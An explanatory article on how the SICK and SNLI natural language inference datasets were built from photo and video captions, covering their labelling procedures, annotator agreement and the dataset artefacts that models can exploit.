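# SNLI and SICK: building inference datasets from image captions, and what models learn from them

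## What natural language inference is, and why datasets were built from captions

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentence taken as true is the premise, and the sentence judged against it is the hypothesis. Older papers call the task recognising textual entailment. Other problems involve NLI too. For example, a question-answering program has to decide whether a passage supports a candidate answer. Researchers also use NLI to test understanding, because a program that labels many varied pairs correctly presumably captures something about what the sentences mean.

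Three labels cover the possible outcomes. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues explained them to crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, using one photo caption, "Two dogs are running through a field." Each sentence below could be a hypothesis for that caption.

| Hypothesis | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors. | entailment | Dogs are animals and fields are outdoors, so this is true if the caption is. |
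| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | neutral | The dogs may be puppies and there may be a stick, or not. |
| The pets are sitting on a couch. | contradiction | The dogs cannot run and sit at the same time. |

Swapping the premise and hypothesis can change the label. If "There are animals outdoors" is the premise, then "Two dogs are running through a field" becomes neutral, since the animals might be cows. The contradiction depends on the same-scene assumption, that the pets and the dogs are the same animals at the same moment.

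Research on the task depends on labelled sentence pairs, and two of the best-known datasets start from descriptions of photos or videos. Marelli, Menini and colleagues (2014) introduced SICK (Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge), a set of about 10,000 English pairs, in *A SICK cure for the evaluation of compositional distributional semantic models*. They altered existing descriptions of photos and videos by rule, and crowdworkers labelled the resulting pairs. Bowman and colleagues released the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has 570,152 pairs, in 2015. Its premises are existing photo captions, and crowdworkers wrote new hypotheses for them without seeing the photos.

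### Logic and the typical reader

SICK was the test material for a competition, and the organisers' report, *SemEval-2014 Task 1* (Marelli, Bentivogli and colleagues, 2014), defines the labels strictly. Sentence A entails sentence B if B must be true whenever A is true. A contradicts B if B is false whenever A is true. The pair is neutral if A leaves the truth of B open.

Natural language inference is broader than what logicians usually mean by inference. In formal logic, a conclusion follows from the form of the sentences alone. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, give the example of "Tom is tall and thin", which entails "Tom is tall" whatever the two adjectives mean. "Tom is thin" also entails "Tom is not overweight", but only because of what the words mean. This is semantic entailment, in which the hypothesis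 is true in every possible world where the premise is true. The step from dogs to animals is another example.

Annotators apply an even looser standard. Most people conclude from "Some students managed to pass the exam" that some students failed, although the sentence would still be true if everyone had passed. Annotators also infer "There are animals outdoors" from a caption about a dog running across a field, ignoring the possibility that the field is indoors.

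The working standard in NLI is therefore what a typical reader would infer. Christopher Manning, later one of SNLI's creators, argued for this standard in a 2006 paper that Arkoudas and Batzoglou quote. He said the judges should be awake, careful, moderately informed people who use their ordinary knowledge of the world, not semanticists. Dataset builders apply this standard by collecting labels from several people and usually taking the majority vote as the gold label, which the dataset treats as correct.

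Arkoudas and Batzoglou call labelling inferences by vote "entailment by democracy". They think it reasonable for studying how people draw inferences in everyday language, but object that a vote provides no norm for judging an inference wrong. People make systematic reasoning errors, and a model could score well by copying them. The objection is probably weaker for captions than for arguments about probability or policy, because people are unlikely to commit the classic fallacies when reading a sentence about two dogs in a field. It does apply to borderline pairs, where the gold label records how a handful of people happened to read two short sentences.

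### Test sets before 2014

An early set of problems leaned towards a logician's idea of inference. It appeared in *Using the Framework* (Cooper, Crouch and colleagues, 1996), a report of the FraCaS project on computational semantics. The problems were written by hand, each with one or more premises and, nearly always, a question. MacCartney, in *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set*, later rewrote the questions as declarative hypotheses and counted 346 problems, 192 with a single premise.

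The problems isolate one feature of language at a time. "Some delegates finished the survey on time" implies that some delegates finished the survey. But "No delegate finished the report on time" does not imply that no delegate finished the report, because somebody may have finished late. Deleting "on time" preserves the truth of the sentence with "some" but not with "no", and a system that only compares words will miss the difference.

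Quantifiers such as these take up 80 of the problems, and temporal reference another 75. The set is good for testing a hand-built system but far too small to train one that learns from examples. Also, 41 of its answers do not fit a plain yes, no or don't know. For example, given "Few great tenors are poor", the official answer to whether there are great tenors who are poor is "Not many".

The Recognising Textual Entailment challenges, competitions that began in 2005, used real text, much of it news. The organisers at first asked only whether a passage entailed a hypothesis. The fourth challenge, in 2008, separated contradictions from cases where the passage leaves the matter open, and SNLI and later datasets kept this three-way division. Bowman and colleagues describe the challenge data as generally high in quality, with labels assigned by hand, but each set had fewer than a thousand examples.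 The material was hard for the systems, whose median accuracy ranged from about 56% to 62% across the first five challenges.

By then many researchers wanted to test compositional distributional semantic models. A distributional model represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers derived from the contexts in which the word appears in a large body of text, so words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. A compositional model combines these vectors into a single representation of a phrase or sentence. A test of how well it does this should include sentence pairs whose relationship depends on word order, negation, the difference between active and passive voice, or words that are synonyms only in some contexts.

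News text is poorly suited to testing composition. A program may fail on a pair because it does not recognise a name or an idiom, or lacks some fact about a politician, and such a failure gives no information about composition. Marelli and colleagues designed SICK to include plenty of generic knowledge (a bride and a groom make a couple) but no encyclopaedic knowledge (who the president of the United States is). Earlier sentence-level tests for compositional models had only a few hundred very short sentences with a fixed structure.

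Above all, Bowman and colleagues wanted a large dataset. Neural networks learn a great many parameters from examples, and they had not yet been competitive at NLI. SICK, with about 4,500 training pairs, was larger than earlier datasets, but Bowman and colleagues thought the increase was too small.

### Why captions, and which captions

Descriptions of pictures suited both purposes, but the captions people write for their own photographs would not have. Hodosh, Young and Hockenmaier (2013), in *Framing Image Description as a Ranking Task*, explain this by the ordinary rules of conversation. Viewers can see the picture, so the caption writer adds what they cannot see, such as who the people are, where they were and what the occasion was. When they checked 100 images from an earlier collection of captioned Flickr photos, 67 of the captions gave information that nobody could have got from the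 picture.

Paid crowdworkers described photographs they knew nothing about. The workers were in the United States and had passed a short spelling and grammar test. The resulting dataset, which the SICK papers call the 8K ImageFlickr set, has 8,092 photos with five captions each. The photos came from six Flickr groups, including "Dogs in Action", and mostly show people or dogs doing something, with few famous people or places. A typical caption is "Bmx biker jumps off of ramp."

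In *From image descriptions to visual denotations*, Young, Lai and colleagues extended this set to 31,783 photos and 158,915 captions under the same guidelines, creating Flickr30k. They illustrate how strangers caption photos differently with the example "Three people setting up a tent", where the photographer would probably write "Our trip to the Olympic Peninsula".

SICK draws on Flickr8k and on the MSR-Video descriptions, pairs of sentences about short video clips that a 2012 competition had used. SNLI takes nearly all its premises from Flickr30k, which contains the Flickr8k photos. Because the two datasets share some source material, a finding that holds for both is weaker evidence about English in general than it would be if their sources were unrelated.

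Several properties made these sentences attractive. They are literal, mostly in the present tense, and about a single visible scene, with "a man" or "two dogs" where a newspaper would have a name. A reader needs no special knowledge and has no dates to work out. Young and colleagues also gave a neat account of why entailment is easy to think about here. They define the visual denotation of a sentence *s* as the set of images that it truthfully describes:

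⟦*s*⟧ = { *i* ∈ *U* : *s* is a truthful description of *i* }

where *U* is a whole collection of images. If *s* entails *s′*, then ⟦*s*⟧ is a subset of ⟦*s′*⟧. Every picture that "a poodle runs on the beach" describes is also one that "a dog runs" describes, so the first sentence entails the second. By dropping modifiers and replacing nouns with more general ones, the team generated a very large number of such relations automatically. Bowman and colleagues considered the resulting labels too noisy for anything beyond supplementary training, which is part of why they turned to human writers.

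The same properties limit the language that captions cover. Captions seldom concern what happened yesterday, what somebody knows, or what ought to happen. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, judged time, belief and modality (words such as "should") to be so rare in SNLI as to be irrelevant to a model's score. Quantifiers and temporal reference together make up nearly half of the FraCaS problems, but a caption about a cyclist on a ramp involves little of either. Many captions are also not full sentences. A parser that Bowman and colleagues ran over their premises analysed about a quarter of them as something else, typically a noun phrase.

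Of the things captions leave out, negation matters most for these datasets. In *Pragmatic factors in image description*, van Miltenburg, Morante and Elliott (2016) found words such as "no", "not" and "without" in only 0.56% of the captions in Flickr30k and 0.54% of those in Microsoft COCO, another large caption collection. People tend to use negation when something is not as they expected, as in "A man without a shirt playing tennis", and missing shirts accounted for 282 of the 896 sentences found in Flickr30k. A "not" in a SICK or SNLI sentence is therefore more likely to have been introduced when the pairs were made than to come from an original caption.

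Captions are not always literal. The caption writers had instructions to describe only what they could see, but one wrote of a man "not enjoying the speech", which is a guess about his state of mind.

### Accuracy and what to compare it with

A model learns from a dataset's training set, whose labels it sees. Researchers use the development set to compare versions of the model and choose settings, and they hold back the test set for the final score so that they cannot tune the model to it, even by accident. SNLI has 550,152 training pairs and 10,000 in each of the other two sets. Each Flickr30k caption appears in only one of the three, so a model is never tested on a premise it saw in training. SICK is split at random into a training half and a test half, with the same proportions of labels in each.

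The usual score is accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the model's label matches the gold label. It means little without a point of comparison, such as the majority-class baseline, which is the accuracy of always giving the most frequent label. This baseline is 56.7% on SICK, where more than half of the pairs are neutral. On SNLI it is 34.3%, barely above the one in three expected from random guessing, because the crowdworkers had to write one hypothesis for each label. An accuracy of 70% is therefore about 13 points above the baseline on SICK and about 36 points above it on SNLI.

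To run older systems that distinguished only entailment from everything else, Bowman and colleagues merged neutral and contradiction into one label. This raised the majority-class baseline, the accuracy of always choosing the most common label, to 71% on SICK and 66% on SNLI. One of those systems counted the word edits needed to turn one sentence into the other. It scored 65.4% on SICK, below the baseline, and 71.9% on SNLI, about six points above its baseline.

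A majority-class baseline measures only how well a model can score by always guessing the most common label. A program that looks at a few words and ignores the relation between the sentences might do much better. Splitting the data does not prevent this, because the training and test pairs come from the same process. Any pattern that the rules or people left in the training pairs also appears in the test pairs, and a model that has learned the pattern scores higher without doing inference.

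## Making sentence pairs by rule: how SICK was built

Most of the sentences in SICK come from a short list of rewriting rules. Marelli and colleagues chose the rules to test compositional models, the simplest of which averages the word vectors. For a sentence of *n* words with vectors *v*₁ to *v*ₙ, the representation is

*s* = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ) / *n*

A sum of word vectors doesn't depend on word order, so the two sentences in the SICK pair "A baby is licking a dog" and "A dog is licking a baby" get the same vector although they describe different events.

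Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik (2016), in *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks*, tested what information is lost when word vectors are averaged into a sentence vector. They trained a simple classifier on active and passive sentences containing the word "school" to decide, from the sentence vector alone, whether the school was doing the action or undergoing it. The classifier was right about 48% of the time with two kinds of averaged vectors, no better than guessing. It was right 91% of the time with vectors from Skip-Thought, a model that keeps information about word order.

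To expose such losses, Marelli and colleagues wanted pairs of sentences that share most of their words but differ in meaning, and pairs that differ in wording but mean nearly the same thing.

### Normalising, expanding and pairing

Marelli and colleagues started with 1,500 pairs of descriptions. Half were pairs of captions for the same Flickr8k photo, taken from 750 randomly chosen photos, and the other half came from the MSR-Video pairs. They illustrate the procedure with a pair about a sea turtle, using the labels S0 to S4.

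| Version | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Original (S0) | A sea turtle is hunting for fish | The turtle followed the fish |
| Normalised (S1) | A sea turtle is hunting for fish | The turtle is following the fish |
| Similar (S2) | A sea turtle is hunting for food | The turtle is following the red fish |
| Contrasting (S3) | A sea turtle is not hunting for fish | The turtle isn't following the fish |
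| Scrambled (S4) | A fish is hunting for a turtle in the sea | The fish is following the turtle |

Two annotators normalised the sentences, and a third person acted as judge. They removed or simplified whatever compositional models could not yet be expected to handle, such as names, dates, modal verbs and multiword expressions. They also turned caption fragments into full sentences with a finite verb and put the verbs into the present progressive, so "followed" became "is following". The first turtle sentence needed no change.

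The cleaning was incomplete. Number words such as "two" are common in SICK. *WordNet for “Easy” Textual Inferences* (Kalouli, Real and de Paiva) reports that 435 different compound nouns survived, although many, like "toy train", are easy to understand from their parts.

In the expansion step, the creators wrote up to three new sentences from each normalised one. For a similar sentence, they might add a modifier ("the red fish"), replace a word with a related one ("food" for "fish") or switch between active and passive. For a contrasting sentence, they mostly changed the grammar, inserting a negation 422 times and reversing a determiner 648 times, for instance by turning "a man" into "no man". Sometimes they used an opposite word instead, as in "near a red barrel" and "far from a red barrel". A scrambled sentence reuses most of the words in different roles. The creators wrote one only where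 the result made sense, so many groups have fewer than two scrambled sentences.

A native speaker then checked the new sentences and removed ungrammatical ones, but some ungrammatical and nonsensical sentences remained. In *SICK-BR*, a Portuguese translation of the dataset, Real, Rodrigues and colleagues list 35 nonsensical sentences, including "A woman is bowling two eggs to a break dancer". They attribute these to the scrambling. In *Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies*, Kalouli, Hu and colleagues (2022) found 71 ungrammatical pairs and 41 absurd ones, together a little over 1% of the dataset.

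A complete group of eight sentences yields 13 pairs. The two normalised sentences are paired with each other, and each is also paired with all six expanded sentences (1 + 2 × 6 = 13). Expanded sentences are never paired with each other. Five of the pairs are similar (the two normalised sentences, plus four pairs with an S2 sentence), four are contrasting and four are scrambled.

If every group were complete, 1,500 groups would produce 19,500 pairs. Without any scrambled sentences, they would still produce 13,500. SICK has 9,840, so many possible sentences or pairs must be missing. That total also includes some unrelated pairs of sentences drawn at random from different groups. Some later work uses a slightly larger version with 9,927 pairs.

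### Ten judgements per pair

Crowdworkers then rated each pair for relatedness, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (very closely related), and judged whether one sentence entailed or contradicted the other. Ten people saw each pair, five in each order. Using both orders made it possible to measure entailment in both directions and evened out any effect of which sentence came first. The workers got a short example of each relation but no detailed guidelines.

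The relatedness score is the average of the ten ratings. Researchers can test a compositional model directly by comparing the similarity of two sentence vectors with this score, without training a classifier to produce labels. The entailment label is the majority vote, and on average 84% of the judgements on a pair agreed with it.

There were two votes per pair, one for each order, and the creators had to combine them into one gold label. Kalouli, Real and de Paiva, in *Correcting Contradictions*, and the same team's WordNet paper give the number of pairs for each combination:

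| Does A entail or contradict B? | Does B entail or contradict A? | Pairs | Gold label |
|---|---|---|---|
| entails | entails | 1,300 | entailment |
| entails | neither | 1,513 | entailment |
| entails | contradicts | 8 | entailment |
| contradicts | contradicts | 1,424 | contradiction |
| contradicts | neither | 327 | neutral |
| neither | contradicts | 276 | neutral |
| neither | neither | 4,992 | neutral |

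SICK contains 2,821 entailments, 1,424 contradictions and 5,595 neutral pairs. Whenever sentence B entails sentence A, A also entails B, presumably because the creators put the entailing sentence first.

SICK labels a pair as a contradiction only if the majority said so in both orders. In logic, if A contradicts B then B contradicts A, but for 603 pairs people saw a contradiction in one order and no relation in the other. SICK labels all 603 neutral. Had one order been enough, it would have had 2,027 contradictions, over 40% more. The rule keeps doubtful contradictions out of the contradiction class, but it mixes them with unrelated pairs in the neutral class.

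Relatedness and entailment overlap a good deal. About 95% of the entailment pairs have a relatedness score of 4 or more. Contradictions mostly score between 3 and 4, since adding "not" to a sentence doesn't change its topic. The relatedness scores are fairly noisy. Real and colleagues noticed that "A woman is riding a horse" and "A woman is not riding a horse" are paired twice, once in each order, with scores of 4.5 and 3.8, although each score already averages both orders.

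The same team checked the entailment labels of 800 pairs, drawn evenly from the three classes, and judged 14 wrong in the original English, all of them entailments. The error rate is low, but the team was checking whether each label was acceptable, and many borderline pairs would pass such a check under more than one label.

### The relation intended and the label given

The rules were designed to produce certain kinds of meaning. They were only loosely tied to labels, and none guaranteed a particular one. According to SICK's creators, an S2 sentence should have a similar meaning, an S3 sentence should be "logically contradictory or at least highly contrasting", and an S4 sentence should have most of the same words but a different meaning.

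The rules count two pairs in the turtle group as similar, although their entailment relations differ. In the first pair, "The turtle is following the red fish" entails "The turtle is following the fish", but the reverse does not hold because the fish may be blue. The second pair matches the red fish sentence with the other normalised sentence, "A sea turtle is hunting for fish", and a careful reader would call it neutral in both directions.

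A rough comparison is possible between the make-up of a complete group and the labels in the finished dataset.

| Type of pair | Share of a complete group | Nearest label | Share of all SICK pairs with that label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 5 of 13 (38%) | entailment | 28.7% |
| Contrasting | 4 of 13 (31%) | contradiction | 14.5% |
| Scrambled | 4 of 13 (31%) | neutral | 56.9% |

The shares would not match exactly even if people had always agreed with the rules, because many groups are incomplete and the unrelated pairs add to the neutral class. But neither fact explains the shortage of contradictions. Contrasting pairs make up a larger part of the groups that lack scrambled sentences, and there cannot be very many unrelated pairs, because only 923 pairs in the dataset have a relatedness score below 2. So contrasting pairs are probably over a quarter of SICK, and only about half of them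 were labeled contradictions.

*NeuralLog* (2021), a paper on a system that combines neural networks with logical rules, gives an example of the split. "A man is playing a guitar" and "A man is not playing a guitar" are labeled contradiction, while "A man is folding a tortilla" and "A man is unfolding a tortilla" are labeled neutral. People who chose neutral for pairs like the tortilla one may well have thought the two sentences were about different men.

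Similar pairs did better, but people also labeled some of them neutral, for the reason the red fish example shows. They labeled most of the scrambled and unrelated pairs neutral, as the creators would have expected, along with nearly all the pairs containing nonsensical or ungrammatical sentences. Real and colleagues suspect that people chose neutral when they could not make sense of the sentences. If so, the neutral class in SICK includes unrelated sentences, scrambled sentences, contrasts that people did not accept as contradictions, and a few sentences that nobody could judge.

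### Control over the language, and its cost

Writing sentences by rule let the creators put in the constructions they cared about, including negation, which captions almost always lack. Yanaka and Mineshima (2022), in *Compositional Evaluation on Japanese Textual Entailment and Similarity*, had a translator put SICK into Japanese with instructions to preserve such constructions, and then counted them with an automatic tagger. They did the same for a Japanese version of SNLI that other researchers had made by machine translation. These are the shares of test pairs containing each construction:

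| Construction | Japanese SICK | Japanese SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 23.1% | 1.7% |
| Quantification | 15.1% | 7.6% |
| Passive voice | 14.1% | 5.8% |

Translation may have changed the figures somewhat, especially for the machine-translated sentences, but it is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one for negation. One version of SICK records the rule used to make each pair, so in principle a researcher can check whether a system fails on, say, passives. People wrote SNLI's hypotheses freely, so a researcher would have to work out afterwards how each one differed from its premise.

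In practice the labels are too uneven for this to work well. Ettinger and colleagues found that 98.9% of the pairs made by adding a modifier are entailments. A program that always answered "entailment" would get nearly all of those pairs right, so a high score on them is not evidence that a program understands modifiers. They also point out that the recorded rules don't cover many features that matter for composition, including who does what to whom.

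The rules also produce many near-duplicate sentences. The 9,840 pairs use only 6,076 different sentences and about 2,000 different words, counting "run" and "running" as one. In their WordNet paper, Kalouli and colleagues found 2,936 pairs, nearly 30% of the dataset, whose sentences differ by at most one word on each side, ignoring "a" and "the". A small program using a dictionary of word relations and a few rules for words like "not" could label 1,651 of them, almost all correctly. The correct label for 1,100 of these was contradiction, usually because one sentence had a negation or an opposing preposition that the other lacked.

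SICK tests word order less than the scrambling step might suggest. Among the pairs with no differing words, Kalouli and colleagues found only 33 in which a change of order altered the meaning, as with the baby and the dog. Most scrambled sentences also add, drop or change a word, so a program that only compares words can still detect a difference.

Eighteen teams submitted systems for the entailment part of the 2014 competition. The median accuracy was 77.1%, far higher than in the earlier textual entailment challenges, and the best system reached 84.6%. The third-place system scored 83.1% without using composition, while systems that used only composition scored around 70%. The organisers concluded that some teams had exploited regularities in SICK, chiefly that negative words and antonyms often indicate the label. One team improved an unofficial run on the relatedness task by using the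 order of the sentences' ID numbers.

*SICK through the SemEval glasses*, a later journal article by the dataset's creators, Bentivogli, Bernardi and colleagues, re-examines the results. When they changed the proportions of the different types of pair, many systems' accuracy shifted noticeably. Many systems also did worse when the sentences became more complicated in ways that did not affect human judgements. A score on SICK therefore depends partly on the mixture of pairs that the rules happened to produce, and a high-scoring system may have learned that mixture as well as, or instead of, how sentences get their meaning.

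## Asking crowdworkers to write the hypotheses: how SNLI was built

Bowman and colleagues saw three faults in existing inference datasets, and SICK had all three to some degree. The datasets were too small to train a neural network. Many contained sentences generated by an algorithm, which in SICK had left patterns that a program could exploit. The datasets also left it unclear whether two sentences referred to the same thing. Two sentences about a boat sinking in different oceans contradict each other if they describe the same boat but not if they describe different boats, so annotators who have to guess will label similar pairs differently.

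To build a large dataset, the SNLI team hired about 2,500 crowdworkers and gave them a task simple enough to do without an annotation manual. Bowman (2016), in *The Stanford NLI Corpus Revisited*, credits photo captions with making this possible, because untrained people can reliably judge descriptions of a scene. To avoid algorithmic sentences, the team let workers write anything that fitted the label, whereas SICK's creators had worked from a list of edits. The team also asked for every hypothesis to be another caption for the same photo, so that workers would normally take a boat mentioned in both sentences to be the same boat.

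### One caption and three requests

Workers did the task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They saw a caption without its photo and wrote three alternative captions, using only the original caption and what they knew about the world. One had to be definitely true of the photo, one possibly true and one definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions gave the examples of animals being outdoors (definitely true), puppies running after a stick (possibly true) and pets sitting on a couch (definitely false).

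Bowman and colleagues hid the photo so that the label would depend on the text alone. A worker who could see that the dogs were puppies might offer "Some puppies are running" as definitely true, but anyone who had only the two sentences would call that pair neutral.

SNLI workers started from a label and wrote a sentence to match it, whereas SICK's annotators labelled existing sentences. SNLI's three labels are therefore almost equally common. *Hyperbolic sentence representations for solving Textual Entailment* (2024) gives their shares of the training set as 33.39% entailment, 33.27% neutral and 33.34% contradiction. But writing to match a label also lets the label influence the worker's choice of words.

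The pay changed several times and averaged about $0.16 per task, according to *Modeling Natural Language Semantics in Learned Representations* (Bowman, 2016), the doctoral thesis that describes SNLI in most detail. If each task covered one caption, the writing took about 190,000 tasks and cost roughly $30,000. The team could not measure how long a task took, but workers on online forums were positive about the pay and the work.

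Workers wrote about 230 hypotheses each on average, though some wrote far more than others. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) notes that the published labels carry no worker identifiers. People outside the team therefore can't study these differences, or tell from the release whether a common phrase comes from hundreds of workers or from a few who wrote a lot.

The instructions linked to a page of frequently asked questions, where the team gave advice on length and complexity, set no minimum length, and allowed bare noun phrases as well as full sentences. They also banned some shortcuts, such as reusing one sentence for many captions, which a few workers had done. In slides for a talk on *A large annotated corpus of entailments and contradictions*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues mention updating the page about ten times "to discourage overly regular data",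 so they knew during collection that workers might fall into habits.

Bowman's group at New York University later published a similar page, *writing sentences*, for another writing task. Workers could not copy the original caption as their definitely correct sentence, and the group asked them not to "stick to a single recipe". For "Two kids play in a park", a worker could write "A car driving down a dirt road" as the definitely incorrect caption, but the group preferred false captions with some connection to the original. A worker could follow all these requests about style and still use the same few ideas whenever a caption had to be false.

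The team did little cleaning. They discarded about 100 pairs that workers had marked as problems, for reasons such as a task submitted too early, unintelligible English, or a source caption like "The image didn't load". They did not correct spelling or grammar.

### The sentences that came back

SNLI has 570,152 pairs, about 58 times as many as SICK. About 4,000 of the training pairs come from a pilot study and have premises from VisualGenome, another collection of image descriptions, which was still under construction when SNLI came out. Their identifiers begin with "vg", so researchers can easily remove them. All the other premises are Flickr30k captions. At three hypotheses per caption, the team would have needed about 189,000 captions, but Flickr30k has only 158,915, so some captions must have been given to workers more than once.

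The premises average 14.1 tokens (words or punctuation marks) and the hypotheses 8.3. Bowman and colleagues observed that workers tended to write as little as they could while still making the judgement clear, and most hypotheses have around seven words. For example, the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" led to the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport". A parser classed 88.9% of the hypotheses as full sentences, compared with 74.0% of the premises.

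Few SNLI hypotheses are near-copies of their premises. Williams and colleagues found that workers could have made 2.5% of them just by deleting words from the premise, and another 1.6% by adding, replacing or moving a single word. In SICK, by contrast, the sentences in nearly 30% of the pairs differ by at most one word on each side. SNLI also has a much larger vocabulary than SICK, with 37,026 different words.

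Bowman tagged 100 random test pairs by hand to see what kinds of inference they involved. In 47, the reader needed ordinary knowledge of the world. For instance, inferring "A girl is playing in snow" from "A girl makes a snow angel" requires knowing how people make snow angels. In 28 pairs, a word in one sentence entailed or excluded a word in the other, and only two pairs contained an idiom. In his thesis, he reports that the hypothesis had a different quantifier from the premise in just four pairs out of 100. The language is mostly fluent, although nine of the 100 pairs had non-standard grammar and three had a typo.

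These counts show the tradeoff in letting crowdworkers write the hypotheses freely. The workers wrote fluent English on a scale that nobody could have reached by editing sentences by hand, and the pairs require a great deal of everyday knowledge. But logical constructions appear only when a worker happens to use one, so SNLI is a poor test of whether a model understands "every" or "no".

Williams and colleagues used almost the same procedure for MultiNLI, a dataset of 433,000 pairs whose premises come from ten kinds of speech and writing. In *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020) compared this procedure with two methods in which a program proposes sentence pairs and people only label them. They concluded that having crowdworkers write the sentences was still the best option known, although they acknowledged that it leaves artefacts.

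### Relabelling a tenth of the pairs

The team then had four other workers label each of 56,951 pairs, about 10% of the dataset. The label the original worker had been writing for counted as a fifth vote. The instructions defined the labels in terms of photos and illustrated them with the caption "A kitten with spots is playing with yarn."

| Option | When to choose it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely correct | Any photo that fits the first caption also fits the second | A cat is playing. |
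| Maybe correct | The second caption fits some of those photos but not others | kitten is playing with yarn on a sofa. |
| Definitely incorrect | No photo that fits the first caption fits the second | A puppy is playing with yarn. |

The first definition restates Young and colleagues' subset account of entailment in everyday words. The puppy example fits its definition only if both captions are about the same animal, since a photo could show a kitten and a puppy sharing the yarn.

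At first the team chose validators by their past approval rate on the site, but found that some were guessing at random. They deleted that work and restricted the task to about 30 trusted workers. The team had also labelled one in every 250 tasks themselves, and paid workers a $1 bonus for each answer that matched theirs, up to $5 a task. Four labels for each of 56,951 pairs comes to about 228,000 judgements. If the trusted group made most of them, each person judged several thousand pairs, and the validation reflects the intuitions of a small, very practised group.

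A pair's gold label is the label that gets at least three of the five votes. If the votes split two, two and one, the pair has no gold label. Such pairs stay in the released files with a dash in place of the label, and researchers leave them out of training and testing.

| Outcome of the five votes | Share of validated pairs |
|---|---|
| All five agree | 58.3% |
| Three or four agree, including the author | 32.9% |
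| Three or four agree on a label the author did not intend | 6.8% |
| No label has three votes | 2.0% |

The gold label matches the author's label for 91.2% of the pairs. This figure slightly overstates how often other people agreed with the author, because the author also votes. If the four validators split evenly between the author's label and another one, the author's vote decides.

Bowman and colleagues emphasise that 98% of the pairs got a gold label, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because at least three of five people choosing among three labels at random would agree on 63% of the pairs. The unanimous pairs are more convincing, since they make up 58.3% of the pairs in SNLI and would make up only about 1% if people voted at random.

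All 20,000 development and test pairs were validated, along with about 37,000 training pairs. The other 513,000 or so training pairs have only their author's label. If they resemble the validated ones, a vote would have changed the label of about 35,000 of them and left another 10,000 without a majority. A neural network can usually tolerate errors at this rate in its training data, but they would be more serious in a test set, so the team had good reason to concentrate the checking there.

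### What kappa measures, and a pair with split votes

Annotators agree some of the time by luck. Fleiss' kappa is a measure of agreement among several annotators that allows for this:

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P* is the probability that two annotators of the same sentence pair gave it the same label, averaged over all pairs. *P*ₑ is the probability that they would have matched if everyone had labelled at random, using each label as often as annotators actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. SNLI's three labels are about equally common, so *P*ₑ is 3 × (1/3)², or one third. The overall kappa is 0.70, so two annotators gave the same label about 80% of the time (*P* ≈ 0.80).

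Kappa can also be calculated for each label separately. It then depends on the probability that a second annotator chooses a label when the first has chosen it, compared with how common that label is overall. The last column below converts each kappa back into that probability, assuming each label makes up a third of the total.

| Label | Fleiss' kappa | Chance that a second annotator agrees |
|---|---|---|
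| Contradiction | 0.77 | 85% |
| Entailment | 0.72 | 81% |
| Neutral | 0.60 | 73% |

On a scale that researchers often use to interpret kappa, "substantial agreement" starts at 0.61. *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (2018) uses that term for its own labels. SNLI as a whole passes the threshold, but its neutral class falls just short. This may be partly because neutral lies between the other two labels, so annotators can move away from it in either direction. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) adds that neutral is a mixture that includes unrelated sentences, hypotheses more specific than their premises, and pairs where the way people use sentences in context, not the meaning of the words, blocks the inference.

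One of the SNLI team's examples badly split the validators' votes. The premise is "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella", and a worker wrote "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella" as the neutral hypothesis. The caption doesn't specify the kind of costume, so neutral seems right. Two of the four validators agreed, while one chose entailment and one chose contradiction. The one who chose entailment may have overlooked the word "fairy", and the one who chose contradiction may have pictured a different costume, but validators gave only labels, so their reasons are unknown.

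This pair's official label is neutral because three of the five annotators chose it. But only three of the ten ways to pick two annotators give matching labels, so agreement on this example is 0.30, slightly less than the one third expected from random labelling. A model that answers "entailment" here loses as much credit as it would for getting a unanimous pair wrong.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, tested how stable such close votes are. They took 1,514 pairs from SNLI's development set whose gold label had only three votes, and collected 100 new labels for each from crowdworkers who had passed a screening test. The most popular label changed for 25% of these pairs, or 3.8% of the whole development set. In one pair, three of the five original annotators said that a caption describing a woman on a bench wearing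 headphones entails "A woman is listening to music," but 93 of the 100 new annotators called the pair neutral.

Some of these reversals happened because five votes are a small sample. The 1,639 new annotators may also have been stricter, because they had practised on clear-cut examples with feedback. But more votes do not always produce a clear label. The premise of another pair describes a person gliding under a huge parachute as the sun rises, and the hypothesis is that the person is "falling to safety". The 100 new labels split evenly between entailment and neutral, so no single gold label can represent them.

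SNLI's level of agreement does not seem to depend on captions. Williams and colleagues had MultiNLI validated in the same way, and 58.2% of its pairs were unanimous, almost exactly SNLI's figure, although its premises include telephone conversations and government reports. Training the workers may matter more. *KLUE* (2021), a set of Korean language tests, kept the same routine of writing and relabelling but first ran a pilot phase to train the workers and revise the guidelines. Its rate of unanimous pairs was 18% higher than SNLI's.

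### What relabelling cannot detect

Validators can check whether a label fits a pair of sentences, but not whether someone could have guessed it without reading the premise. For "A man inspects the uniform of a figure in some East Asian country", a worker wrote the false caption "The man is sleeping", and all five votes were for contradiction, which is plainly correct. But suppose that many workers who need a false caption write about someone sleeping, since a sleeping person cannot be doing most of the things that captions describe. The word "sleeping" would then predict contradiction whatever the premise was, even though all of those labels were correct.

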